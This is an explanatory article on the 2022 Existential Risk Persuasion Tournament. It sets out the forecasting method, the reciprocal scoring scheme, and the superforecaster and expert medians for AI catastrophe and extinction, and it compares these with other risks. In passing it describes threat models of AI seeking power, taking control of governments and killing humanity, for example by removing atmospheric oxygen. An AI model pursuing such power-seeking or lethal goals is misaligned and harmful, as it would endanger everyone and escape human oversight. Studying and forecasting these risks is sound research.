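# Forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

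## How the tournament worked and what it asked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. FRI brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting. It asked them how likely various disasters were and paid them to argue about the answers. The threats included nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence, and the two groups ended furthest apart on AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

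FRI's leaders are Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Josh Rosenberg, and Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades. Karger explained the origin of the tournament in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his estimates of the main risks to humanity, and many people were citing the table although it held only one man's opinions. COVID-19 had arrived at about the same time, and some people claimed to have predicted it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what many informed people expected, but found only isolated sources such as a quick conference poll and some think-tank reports that gave a number. These were hard to compare because an "AI risk"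 could mean anything from public annoyance to human extinction. FRI spent about six months writing definitions before anyone made a forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also had scientific reasons for running the tournament. Karger said that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Extinction questions have probabilities far below that range and take decades to settle. FRI wanted to learn how to get useful forecasts on such questions, and whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. It also wanted to know whether accuracy on short-term questions goes with any particular view of the long term, according to its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025).

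### Who took part

A superforecaster is a generalist who has done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Tetlock identified the first superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project, an earlier government-funded research programme on forecasting. Over a year or two, they gave very accurate answers to questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be, and later research suggests that the skill lasts. Nearly all of that record concerns events less than two years away, and superforecasters' accuracy on questions about 2100 is still untested.

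Tetlock's team recruited the experts through an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, posted in the spring of 2022. Applicants should have studied existential risk "formally or informally", and anyone unsure of qualifying could apply anyway. Applicants had to promise at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. In return, the team offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and a training module that had improved people's forecasts in a randomised trial. The application form contained forecasting questions, and ten applicants would win $2,000 in a draw that favoured accurate answers.

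FRI then had two analysts independently sort the applicants by publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and in what field. Where the analysts disagreed, a third person decided after a group discussion. This account comes from a footnote in the working paper, which a reader copied beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023), an outside analysis that relies heavily on the XPT's pandemic forecasts, describes the typical expert as someone from an academic department, a research lab or a think tank. People disagree about how well these volunteers represented their fields.

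The published participant counts do not agree. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts jointly with FRI, gives 169 participants, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Yet the table in the same write-up shows 88 superforecasters answering each AI question, which is impossible if only 80 took part. The most likely explanation is that the two numbers were swapped, and that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. That would mean one superforecaster skipped the AI questions, and it is compatible with Karger's recollection of "between 80 and 100" experts. The discrepancy does not affect the forecasts, since each median is reported with its own number of respondents.

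The 12% forecast for AI catastrophe comes from 30 AI experts, and the 3% forecast for AI extinction comes from 29. The other experts, who worked on nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general, also forecast AI risk, but these figures exclude their answers. FRI also polled members of the public online for comparison, outside the tournament.

### The four stages

Participants began alone. Each one submitted forecasts without seeing anybody else's, which gave FRI a starting point from which to measure any later movement.

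In the second stage, FRI put superforecasters and experts into separate teams. Each expert team mixed fields, so a specialist in pandemics might discuss AI with a specialist in nuclear war. After the discussion, everyone could revise their forecasts.

FRI then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. Participants were supposed to persuade each other in this third stage. Generalists who doubted that AI could kill large numbers of people now had to answer specialists who worked on the problem, and the specialists had to answer people with better forecasting records. Members again revised their forecasts individually, and teams did not have to agree on a number.

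In the last stage, FRI let each team read the other teams' forecasts and arguments. Members could then change their own forecasts one more time if they found something new. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and Karger estimates that they wrote more than five million words in total. Each team also summarized the main arguments its members had made for high and low forecasts on a question. These summaries are the best record of why participants held their views. According to Clancy, participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, far more than people spend on an ordinary expert survey.

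### What counted as a catastrophe and as extinction

Everyone had to answer the core questions about existential risk. Each person also received a random selection from 45 nearer-term or more measurable questions, and some chose to answer all of them. Several of these concerned AI: how much the largest training run would cost, when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and when AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers. Clancy counts 59 questions in the whole tournament and FRI counts 172 in its 2025 review, presumably because FRI treats each date within a question as a separate question.

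Two core questions dealt with AI, and FRI put both of them for three dates, 2030, 2050 and 2100.

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. With about eight billion people alive in 2022, 10% is about 800 million. The parallel questions on pathogens, which Clancy reproduces, used a 1% threshold and state that the percentage is of the people alive when the five years begin.

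The tournament defined AI extinction slightly more broadly than the word suggests. FRI asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". A catastrophe that left a few thousand survivors would therefore count as extinction, but one that left 50,000 would not, even though more than 99.999% of humanity would have died.

The forecasts are cumulative. An event in 2029 counts towards all three dates, so a consistent forecaster's probability can only stay level or rise from 2030 to 2100. Extinction also falls almost entirely within catastrophe, because it is hard for the population to fall from eight billion to 5,000 without a tenth of people dying in some five-year period. A very slow decline through falling births might be an exception. Most of the 3% is therefore included in the 12%, and adding the two would count the same outcomes twice.

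Both definitions are based on deaths, so they leave out much of what worries people about AI. If AI systems took control of every government but left the population alive, neither question would resolve as yes. Neither would resolve as yes if AI killed 800 million people evenly over thirty years. Ord's table in *The Precipice* uses a broader definition, the "destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which can include a permanent loss of control with billions of survivors. His 10% for AI over the coming century is therefore not directly comparable with any number from the XPT, although people often compare them.

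Comparisons between AI and engineered pandemics also need some care. FRI's funders worried that a public debate on how a pathogen might kill billions could help someone build one. FRI therefore left the questions about pathogens killing more than 10% of humanity, or all of it, out of the main tournament and asked them in a one-off survey afterwards. Participants first made their AI forecasts alone and then had three chances to revise them in light of other people's arguments, but they had no such chance to revise the corresponding pathogen forecasts.

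### Why the headline figures are medians

FRI reports the median of each group, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest.

A median is useful mainly because one extreme answer cannot move it far, which matters a great deal when probabilities are very small. Suppose 87 of 88 forecasters put an event at 0.0001% and the last puts it at 20%. The median is 0.0001%, but the average is about 0.23%, more than two thousand times as high, almost entirely because of one person. Forecasts of AI extinction were lopsided in this way, with most superforecasters close to zero and a few far above.

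Some evidence suggests that medians also forecast better than individuals. On the 38 XPT questions whose answers were known by 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the group median beat individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. This is a good reason to prefer the median to a randomly chosen participant's forecast, but a weaker reason to prefer it to the mean. Policymakers may also need to hear from the few people far above the middle. A median of 0.38% is compatible with a sizeable minority who think extinction is much more likely.

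The medians also don't show how unsure individual forecasters were, and neither do the confidence intervals that the Forecasting Research Institute gives around them. Those intervals look narrow, but they measure how precisely the sample estimates each group's median, as an exchange beneath the institute's announcement makes clear.

### How FRI paid for forecasts that nobody can check yet

Forecasting tournaments normally pay for accuracy. The organisers wait to see whether an event happens, then reward the forecasters who gave the actual outcome a high probability. FRI kept this method for the questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030.

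The method has a flaw for extinction questions, even for the 2030 forecasts. If AI has killed everyone by then, no one will be left to pay or collect the prize, so a forecaster who cared only about the prize would answer zero whatever he believed.

Separate prizes went to good written arguments. The recruitment call asked for explanations that would change people's views "in the right direction", and Hadshar describes the aim as rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. FRI did not want to reward persuasiveness alone, since a persuasive person can lead others away from the truth as easily as towards it. FRI cannot observe whether a rationale improved accuracy on the distant questions, so it experimented with bonuses for participants who wrote persuasively and also predicted other participants' forecasts well.

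That second skill is the basis of reciprocal scoring, the method FRI used for every question with a date after 2030. The organisers score forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts, so they don't have to wait for the event. In rough outline, each XPT participant gave her own probability, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would each answer. Once all the answers were in, FRI compared her predictions with the two groups' actual answers and gave her a higher score the closer she had come.

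In an invented example, the tournament asks how likely it is that 1,000 people will be living on the Moon by 2100. Ana and Ben both take part. The superforecasters' median answer is 12% and the experts' is 20%.

| | Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Total miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 10% | 25% | 2 + 5 = 7 points |
| Ben | 5% | 5% | 8% | 7 + 12 = 19 points |

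Ana wins, although her own forecast of 30% is well above what either group thinks. In this simplified version, the score measures only how well each person understood the other participants, and Ana understood them better than Ben did. She also gets her result within days instead of waiting until 2100.

Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts could lead them toward the truth. In the basic version, the organisers take forecasters known to be accurate, split them at random into two teams, and ask each team to predict the other's median. Because the teams cannot coordinate, a member's best clue to the other team's median is what the evidence supports, so she studies the evidence and expects the other team to do the same. If everybody reasons like this,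 nobody can earn more by doing anything else, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

It is not the only possible equilibrium, as the three authors acknowledge. If both teams expect everyone to guess 1% without doing the work, that guess earns the full payment, and a forecaster who works hard and arrives at 7% loses money. The scheme therefore depends on ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. Karger and colleagues call the method a "silver standard", below the gold standard of scoring against real events, and advise caution until there is evidence that it predicts those events well.

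Unlike in the basic version, XPT participants predicted the forecasts of two groups whose general outlook they knew and whose members they had debated, and they gave their own forecasts separately. The headline medians come from those separate answers. As Hadshar describes the scoring, someone who believed in a 20% chance of extinction and someone who believed in 0.1% could earn the same reward if they predicted the other participants equally well. The payment gave people a reason to study the question and listen to the other side, and little reason to distort their own forecast, but it did not directly reward them for getting that forecast right. It is still unknown whether people who score well in this way are also better judges of the distant future.

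The tournament used reciprocal scoring for all the AI forecasts for 2050 and 2100, including the 2.13% and the 12%. Only the 2030 forecasts will be scored against what actually happens.

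## The forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction, and what they leave over

The figures for 2100 are only the best known of the answers to the two AI questions. Hadshar gives the medians of the final forecasts:

| Outcome | Group | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
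| | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Expressed as odds, the superforecasters' median forecast of human extinction from AI is one in a million by 2030 and about one in 260 by 2100. The AI experts' median is one in 5,000 by 2030 and one in 33 by 2100.

The gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts shrinks for later dates when measured as a ratio, but grows when measured in percentage points. The experts' probability of catastrophe is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 7 times for 2050 and 5.6 times for 2100, while the difference grows from a third of a percentage point to almost ten points. For extinction, the ratio falls from 200 to 37 to 8 over the same dates, while the difference grows from 0.02 points to 2.6.

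Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that ratios and percentage-point differences are both useful. Ratios are useful for deciding how much prevention is worth, which involves multiplying a probability by the size of the loss, because a probability eight times as high makes the expected loss eight times as high. Percentage points are useful for keeping a risk below a fixed level. If a government wanted the chance of AI catastrophe below 5%, it would already have succeeded according to the superforecasters' median, but would have to cut the risk by more than half according to the experts' median.

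The superforecasters also placed extinction later. They put less than a tenth of their 0.38% risk (0.03 percentage points) in the period before the end of 2050, while the AI experts put over a third of their 3% in that period. The superforecasters' average yearly risk is nearly five times as high after 2050 as in the two decades before, whereas the experts' falls by about 30%. On these numbers, the experts saw the 2030s and 2040s as the most dangerous years, and the superforecasters thought that AI able to kill everyone would come later, if at all.

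### The remainder

An AI catastrophe here means that AI kills a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' forecast leaves a 97.87% probability that this will not happen by 2100. The AI experts were more worried, but their forecast still leaves an 88% probability, which makes avoiding a catastrophe about seven times as likely as having one.

The remaining probability covers worlds in which AI cures most diseases, worlds in which it falls short of expectations, and worlds in which a nuclear war kills two billion people. It also covers some very bad outcomes from AI itself, such as an attack that kills 5% of humanity. A participant who gave AI catastrophe a 2% chance may have been optimistic or pessimistic about the other 98%.

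Since AI extinction falls almost entirely within AI catastrophe, a second subtraction gives the probability of a catastrophe that leaves at least 5,000 people alive. This makes three outcomes, which together add up to 100%:

| | Superforecasters, by 2050 | AI experts, by 2050 | Superforecasters, by 2100 | AI experts, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 99.27% | 95% | 97.87% | 88% |
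| AI catastrophe short of extinction | 0.70% | 3.9% | 1.75% | 9% |
| AI extinction | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction as a share of all AI catastrophe | 4% | 22% | 18% | 25% |

Both groups' median forecasts put most of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 on events that humanity survives. Extinction can still account for most of the expected deaths, because it kills so many more people. Suppose a catastrophe short of extinction kills 800 million people, the fewest that would qualify, and extinction kills all eight billion. The superforecasters' figures then imply about 44 million expected deaths by 2100, 30 million of them from extinction. The experts' figures imply about 312 million, 240 million of them from extinction. The true totals would be higher, since many catastrophes would kill more than the minimum.

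### Where the gap on extinction comes from

A forecaster can think AI extinction unlikely for two reasons. She may doubt that AI will ever kill a tenth of humanity, or she may accept that it could and doubt that it would then kill almost everyone else. The two doubts multiply:

chance of AI extinction = chance of AI catastrophe × chance that a catastrophe becomes extinction

The superforecasters' medians give a 2.13% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 and an 18% chance that a catastrophe becomes extinction, which multiply to a 0.38% chance of extinction. The experts' medians give 12% and 25%, which multiply to 3%. The experts' extinction figure is about 7.9 times the superforecasters', because their figure for catastrophe is 5.6 times as high and their figure for catastrophe becoming extinction is 1.4 times as high.

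Most of the disagreement about extinction by 2100 is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is. If the superforecasters had accepted the experts' 12% chance of catastrophe and kept their own 18% chance of extinction given a catastrophe, their extinction forecast would have risen from 0.38% to 2.1%, most of the way to the experts' 3%. If they had kept their own 2.13% chance of catastrophe and accepted the experts' 25% chance of extinction given a catastrophe, their forecast would have risen only to 0.53%.

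The split for 2050 is quite different. The experts' extinction figure is 37 times the superforecasters', which combines a 6.8-fold gap on the chance of catastrophe and a 5.4-fold gap on the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply that only one AI catastrophe in 25 before mid-century would end in extinction, against more than one in five for the experts. The superforecasters may have expected AI before 2050 to be strong enough to help cause a terrible war or epidemic but too weak to kill the survivors, though the medians alone can't confirm this. Their extinction forecast of 0.03% is also so close to zero that a small change in how people rounded their answers would alter the one-in-25 share a good deal.

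These calculations also treat each group's medians as though they were the views of a single person, and they are not. The remainder is safe in this respect. If every forecast of catastrophe is turned into a forecast of no catastrophe, the person in the middle stays in the middle, so 97.87% and 88% are true medians. Differences and ratios between two questions have no such guarantee, because a different person may stand in the middle on each question. Three invented forecasters show what can go wrong:

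| | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| Dev | 4% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Emil | 10% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Median of each column | 4% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 5%, which matches none of the three people's actual shares and is twice the median of those shares. The 18% and 25% in the XPT could be wrong for the same reason. Also, one more AI expert answered the catastrophe question than the extinction question. The 5.6-fold gap on catastrophe is more reliable because it compares two medians on one question. The 1.4-fold gap between 18% and 25% is small enough that the individual answers might show no difference, or a larger one.

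### How much people in the same group disagreed

Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, used FRI's data to measure how widely the individual answers ranged. His figures combine all 163 participants who answered the question on AI extinction by 2100, so they include the experts on nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects. He published them as yearly rates for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. Converted back to the whole period, they come to roughly this:

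| Position among the answers above zero | Chance of AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Lowest | one in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | one in a million |
| Median | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 37% |
| Highest | 92% |

The answer at the 95th percentile is nearly 400,000 times the answer at the 5th, a far larger gap than the eightfold one between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts'. Participants also disagreed far more about AI than about nuclear war. In Grilo's yearly figures, the ratio between the same two percentiles is about 489,000 for AI extinction and about 5,800 for nuclear extinction.

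Ratios exaggerate some of this disagreement. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in 100 billion would probably make the same decisions about AI. The ratio between 1% and 37% is much smaller, but the difference would matter enormously to a government or a parent.

Seven of the 163 answered exactly zero, and six of the seven were superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. Grilo considers such answers unreasonable and left them out of his averages, though he supposes that the forecasters meant a tiny number. That explanation is more likely, but it is a little surprising that people known for using probabilities carefully would write zero when they meant a tiny number.

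The superforecasters were also far from unanimous in giving low forecasts. In the first stage, one of them put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 21.9%, while the group's final median was one in a million. Another participant, who commented on Hadshar's post, had put AI extinction at 22% during the tournament. This person suspected that others avoided going above 10% because the question's background material quoted Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as the pessimistic view. If so, the forecasts would have spread further upward without those examples.

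With answers this scattered, the choice of average matters about as much as the choice of group. Suppose three forecasters answer 0.0001%, 1% and 30%. Their median is 1%, their mean is 10.3%, and their geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three probabilities multiplied together, is 0.14%. An answer 100 times lower than the others lowers the geometric mean by the same factor as an answer 100 times higher would raise it. If any forecaster answers zero, the geometric mean is zero.

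The XPT answers show much the same pattern. From them, Grilo calculates a median AI extinction risk of 0.0129% a year, a mean of 0.120% and a geometric mean of 0.00548%. Over the whole period, these yearly rates correspond to about 1%, 9% and 0.4% respectively, although averaging the participants' whole-period forecasts directly would give a mean somewhat below 9%. The mean yearly risk is about nine times the median, a slightly larger ratio than that between the AI experts' median and the superforecasters'.

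A reasonable argument for using the mean is that if you had no idea which participant to believe and picked one at random, your own probability of extinction would be the mean of all their forecasts. The few people who answered 30% or 90% would count in proportion to their numbers, as they should if one of them might be right. But the argument assumes that every answer deserves equal trust, and some probably did not. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted by a reader beneath Hadshar's post, complained of forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Careless answers like these distort a mean more than a median.

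Medians can still shift when the group changes. FRI ran a further survey after the tournament, and Hadshar also gives the median XPT forecasts of the people who answered it. For AI extinction by 2100, these are 0.225% among 78 superforecasters and 2% among 21 AI experts, against 0.38% and 3% in the full groups. Leaving out about ten superforecasters cut their median by two-fifths, so the second decimal in 0.38% should be given little weight. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' hardly changed, rising from about eight to about nine.

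Using a different average cannot correct an error that most participants share. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such an error would also be hard to detect. If a crowd forecasts events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance, probably none of the events will happen, so a forecaster who said 1% will look as good as one who said one in a billion. People may be bad at telling such small probabilities apart, so even the superforecasters' figure could be too high. Karger also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts, since both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

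### AI compared with other threats

The superforecasters did not regard AI as the likeliest cause of mass death. Their medians for 2100, again from Hadshar, were:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
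| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The pathogens row adds two separate forecasts from the survey FRI ran after the tournament. The last row comes from separate questions about all causes combined.

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI five times as likely to cause extinction. They evidently thought that a nuclear war would leave many survivors, and that AI, in the unlikely event that it killed a tenth of humanity, had a fair chance of killing the rest. For the earlier date of 2030, however, they considered nuclear weapons ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction, while for 2050 they considered AI three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so.

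Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree about the relative size of these extinction risks, though not the absolute numbers. That is roughly true of nuclear war and natural disasters, but not of AI. Ord's 10% for AI is 100 times his 0.1% for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figure for AI is only about five times their figure for nuclear war. Ord's broader definition may explain part of this difference, since it would include a world permanently controlled by AI, and nuclear war has no obvious equivalent.

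In relative terms, the experts and superforecasters disagreed about nuclear extinction almost as much as about AI extinction. The nuclear experts' median for nuclear extinction was 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI extinction is 7.9. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but it measures the gap in percentage points. That gap is larger for AI mainly because both groups gave AI higher probabilities.

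Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of about 0.004% for extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this was one of his favourite findings. He had wondered whether experts would simply be more worried about everything, perhaps because they handle small probabilities badly. The agreement on natural disasters counts against that explanation. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids strike the Earth from millions of years of evidence. The two groups agreed when they had such a record to start from, but nobody has a comparable one for AI or for nuclear war between great powers.

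Although the superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe, they wanted to spend more of any new money on AI. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the various risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. In the later survey, the superforecasters gave the largest share of this money to nuclear weapons and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as neglected compared with nuclear weapons, on which governments already spend a great deal.

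### All causes together

The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 were a 9% chance of catastrophe from any cause and a 1% chance of extinction. The experts' medians were 20% and 6%. The experts' figures come from all the specialists in the tournament, so dividing the AI experts' 12% for AI catastrophe by 20% does not show how much of the total risk either group attributed to AI.

Another XPT question gives a rough check on the extinction figures. Participants forecast the year in which humanity will die out and gave a range they were 90% sure would contain it. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the answers with FRI, reports that the range starts at 2080 for the experts and 2250 for the superforecasters. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance of an earlier date, so the experts implied a 5% chance of extinction by 2080, which fits well with their forecast of 6% by 2100. The superforecasters implied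 5% by 2250, which is compatible with their forecast of 1% by 2100.

Outside the tournament, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a figure close to the experts'. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that their mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. This is a mean rather than a median, and "near-extinction" is a looser condition than fewer than 5,000 survivors. Both differences probably raise the number, so it supports the experts' forecast less than it seems to.

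The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills a tenth of humanity, was 9.05% for all causes and 2.13% for AI. Someone who held both medians would see an almost 7% chance that something other than AI causes a catastrophe and AI does not. About one in 14 of the futures without an AI catastrophe would therefore still include a catastrophe from another cause. The chance of reaching 2100 without any catastrophe would be about 91%, compared with 97.87% for avoiding one caused by AI.

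The superforecasters' figures for the four separate risks add up to about 8% for catastrophe, close to the 9.05% they gave for all causes, but to only 0.47% for extinction, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes. Some of the difference may come from causes missing from the list, such as climate change or a technology that nobody has invented yet. Participants may also have been inconsistent, since few people add up their answers to dozens of questions.

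Using medians could also explain part of it. If three forecasters each give 3% to a different threat and zero to the other two, the median for each threat is zero, even though all three forecasters put the total at 3%. This effect was probably weaker in the XPT, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high forecasts for AI tended to give high forecasts for pathogens and nuclear weapons too.

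Even for a single forecaster, adding the risks would usually overstate the total. If AI launched nuclear missiles that killed a billion people, the catastrophe could count under both AI and nuclear weapons, so the sum would include it twice. Adding unrelated risks also overstates the total, because both catastrophes may happen before 2100. A 12% risk and an independent 10% risk give a 20.8% chance of at least one catastrophe, rather than 22%.

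One disaster can also make another less likely. A nuclear war in the 2040s that destroyed computer chip factories might prevent an AI catastrophe in the 2060s. A careful forecaster of AI risk would account for this, so a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons could slightly raise the risk from AI while lowering the total risk. In other cases, disasters can combine. An epidemic and a war that each killed 6% of humanity in the same five years would together pass the 10% threshold for a catastrophe, although neither would pass it alone.

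The famine forecasts show how these causes overlap. FRI asked how likely it was that worldwide production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within three years. Williams reports that both groups put this at around 6% by 2100. Most participants thought nuclear war was the most likely cause, but some also named AI, climate change and biological events. A famine on that scale could easily kill more than a tenth of humanity, and a forecaster would then have to decide whether to attribute the deaths to the lack of food, the war that destroyed the harvest, or an AI system that had helped start the war.

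## The case for low estimates

People who gave low forecasts left two records of their reasons. One is the XPT teams' written summaries, which Hadshar sorts and quotes. The other comes from a smaller FRI project in the spring of 2023, in which 11 "skeptics" about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in discussion with 11 "concerned" participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes both sides under invented first names. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the skeptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%.

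The skeptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The skeptics' case for low estimates is mostly about why such AI would not kill nearly everyone by then.

### Many steps must all go wrong

For AI to cause extinction by 2100, someone has to build a system far more capable than people. The system has to pursue goals that conflict with human survival and obtain the means to kill, and people have to fail to stop it. All of this has to happen within 77 years of the 2023 project, and if any step does not, AI will not cause extinction by then. Three of the 11 skeptics named this argument as their main disagreement with the concerned group.

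Multiplying several uncertain steps quickly produces a small number:

| Chance of each step | All of four steps | All of six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 26% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 0.81% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

Joe Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps. Hadshar lists four of them, all for the period to 2070. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically, and an 80% chance of strong incentives to build it. He then gave a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and a 65% chance that some of the unsafe ones seek power in very damaging ways. The product is 13.5%, and his remaining steps lower the chance of existential catastrophe to 5%.

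One of the 2023 skeptics answered a series of questions taken from Carlsmith, multiplied the probabilities, and got about a hundredth of their overall forecast of 0.2%. They found the multiplication useful and lowered the overall forecast, but only to 0.1%. They explained that they had been keeping it high because the date was so distant and because they disliked forecasting zero.

That distrust is reasonable, mainly because the steps may share a cause. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four steps a 30% chance and multiplies them to get 0.81%. She chose 30% because she doesn't know how hard AI is to control. She sees a 25% chance that control is very hard, which would make each step 90% likely, and a 75% chance that it is fairly easy, which would make each step 10% likely. Each step still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of all four is about 16%, twenty times her first answer. Almost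 all of that 16% comes from the possibility that control is very hard.

The correct method is to estimate how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened. This can also lower the overall estimate: if early accidents frighten governments into action, the later steps become less likely than they seemed when considered alone.

A single chain also describes only one route to disaster. XPT teams mentioned engineered pathogens, nuclear war, attacks on supply chains, self-replicating nanomachines and technologies not yet imagined. If five independent routes each had a 0.81% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 4%. A participant who commented on Hadshar's post suspected that people drift towards 50% when they cannot picture a step clearly. Multiplying four or five such guesses gives between 3% and 6%, whatever the true probability is.

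The concerned group could use the same multiplication to argue for a higher estimate. If survival requires four safeguards to work and each has an 80% chance of working, humanity's chance of survival is only 41%. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Yael, also in the concerned group, summarised each side's best arguments by writing that extinction requires many things to happen and so does avoiding it. Counting steps alone is therefore weak evidence for a low estimate. The skeptics also need reasons to think that the individual steps are unlikely, which they try to give in most of their other arguments.

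### Killing everyone is hard

AI would have to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, or about one in every 1.6 million, to meet the XPT's threshold for extinction. A virus that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave eight million survivors. XPT teams pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes have about ten thousand members. In the 2023 project, a skeptic called Ike added that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live at subsistence level in rural areas.

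AI would also need a reason to kill remote tribes. One XPT team compared these tribes to raccoons, which pose too little threat to humans to be worth exterminating. Kim, another skeptic, thought that an AI weak enough to be threatened by humanity would probably fail to exterminate it, and that an AI strong enough to succeed would have little need to.

These arguments work better against an AI that hunts people down than against one that makes the planet uninhabitable while pursuing another goal. Living on a remote island would not help if, as XPT teams imagined, an AI removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, or cooled the Earth because computers run better in the cold.

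Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether the skeptics would change their minds if exterminating humanity took less than 0.1% of an AI's resources. Flint, a skeptic who had considered extinction highly improbable, agreed that this would sway him. Pascal thought extermination would still take more than that if AI raised world output by 15% a year for thirty years without any radically new technology, but could take less if output grew by 30% a year for more than thirty years. The difficulty of killing everyone therefore depends heavily on how fast AI transforms the economy, which the two groups also disagreed about.

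A separate question in the 2023 project shows how much this argument can explain. FRI asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Up to about three billion people could survive such an event, so the answer doesn't depend on whether people in remote villages and Arctic towns survive.

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Skeptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio |
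|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% | about 170 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years | 1% | 32% | 32 |

Including outcomes with survivors makes the ratio between the two groups' forecasts about five times smaller, so the difficulty of killing everyone accounts for part of the disagreement. But a 32-fold gap remains, and in percentage points the gap grows from about 20 to 31. In the tournament, too, most of the gap on extinction by 2100 came from disagreement about the chance of any catastrophe. The absolute size of the gap in 2023 is less informative, because FRI chose the two groups for their strong disagreement.

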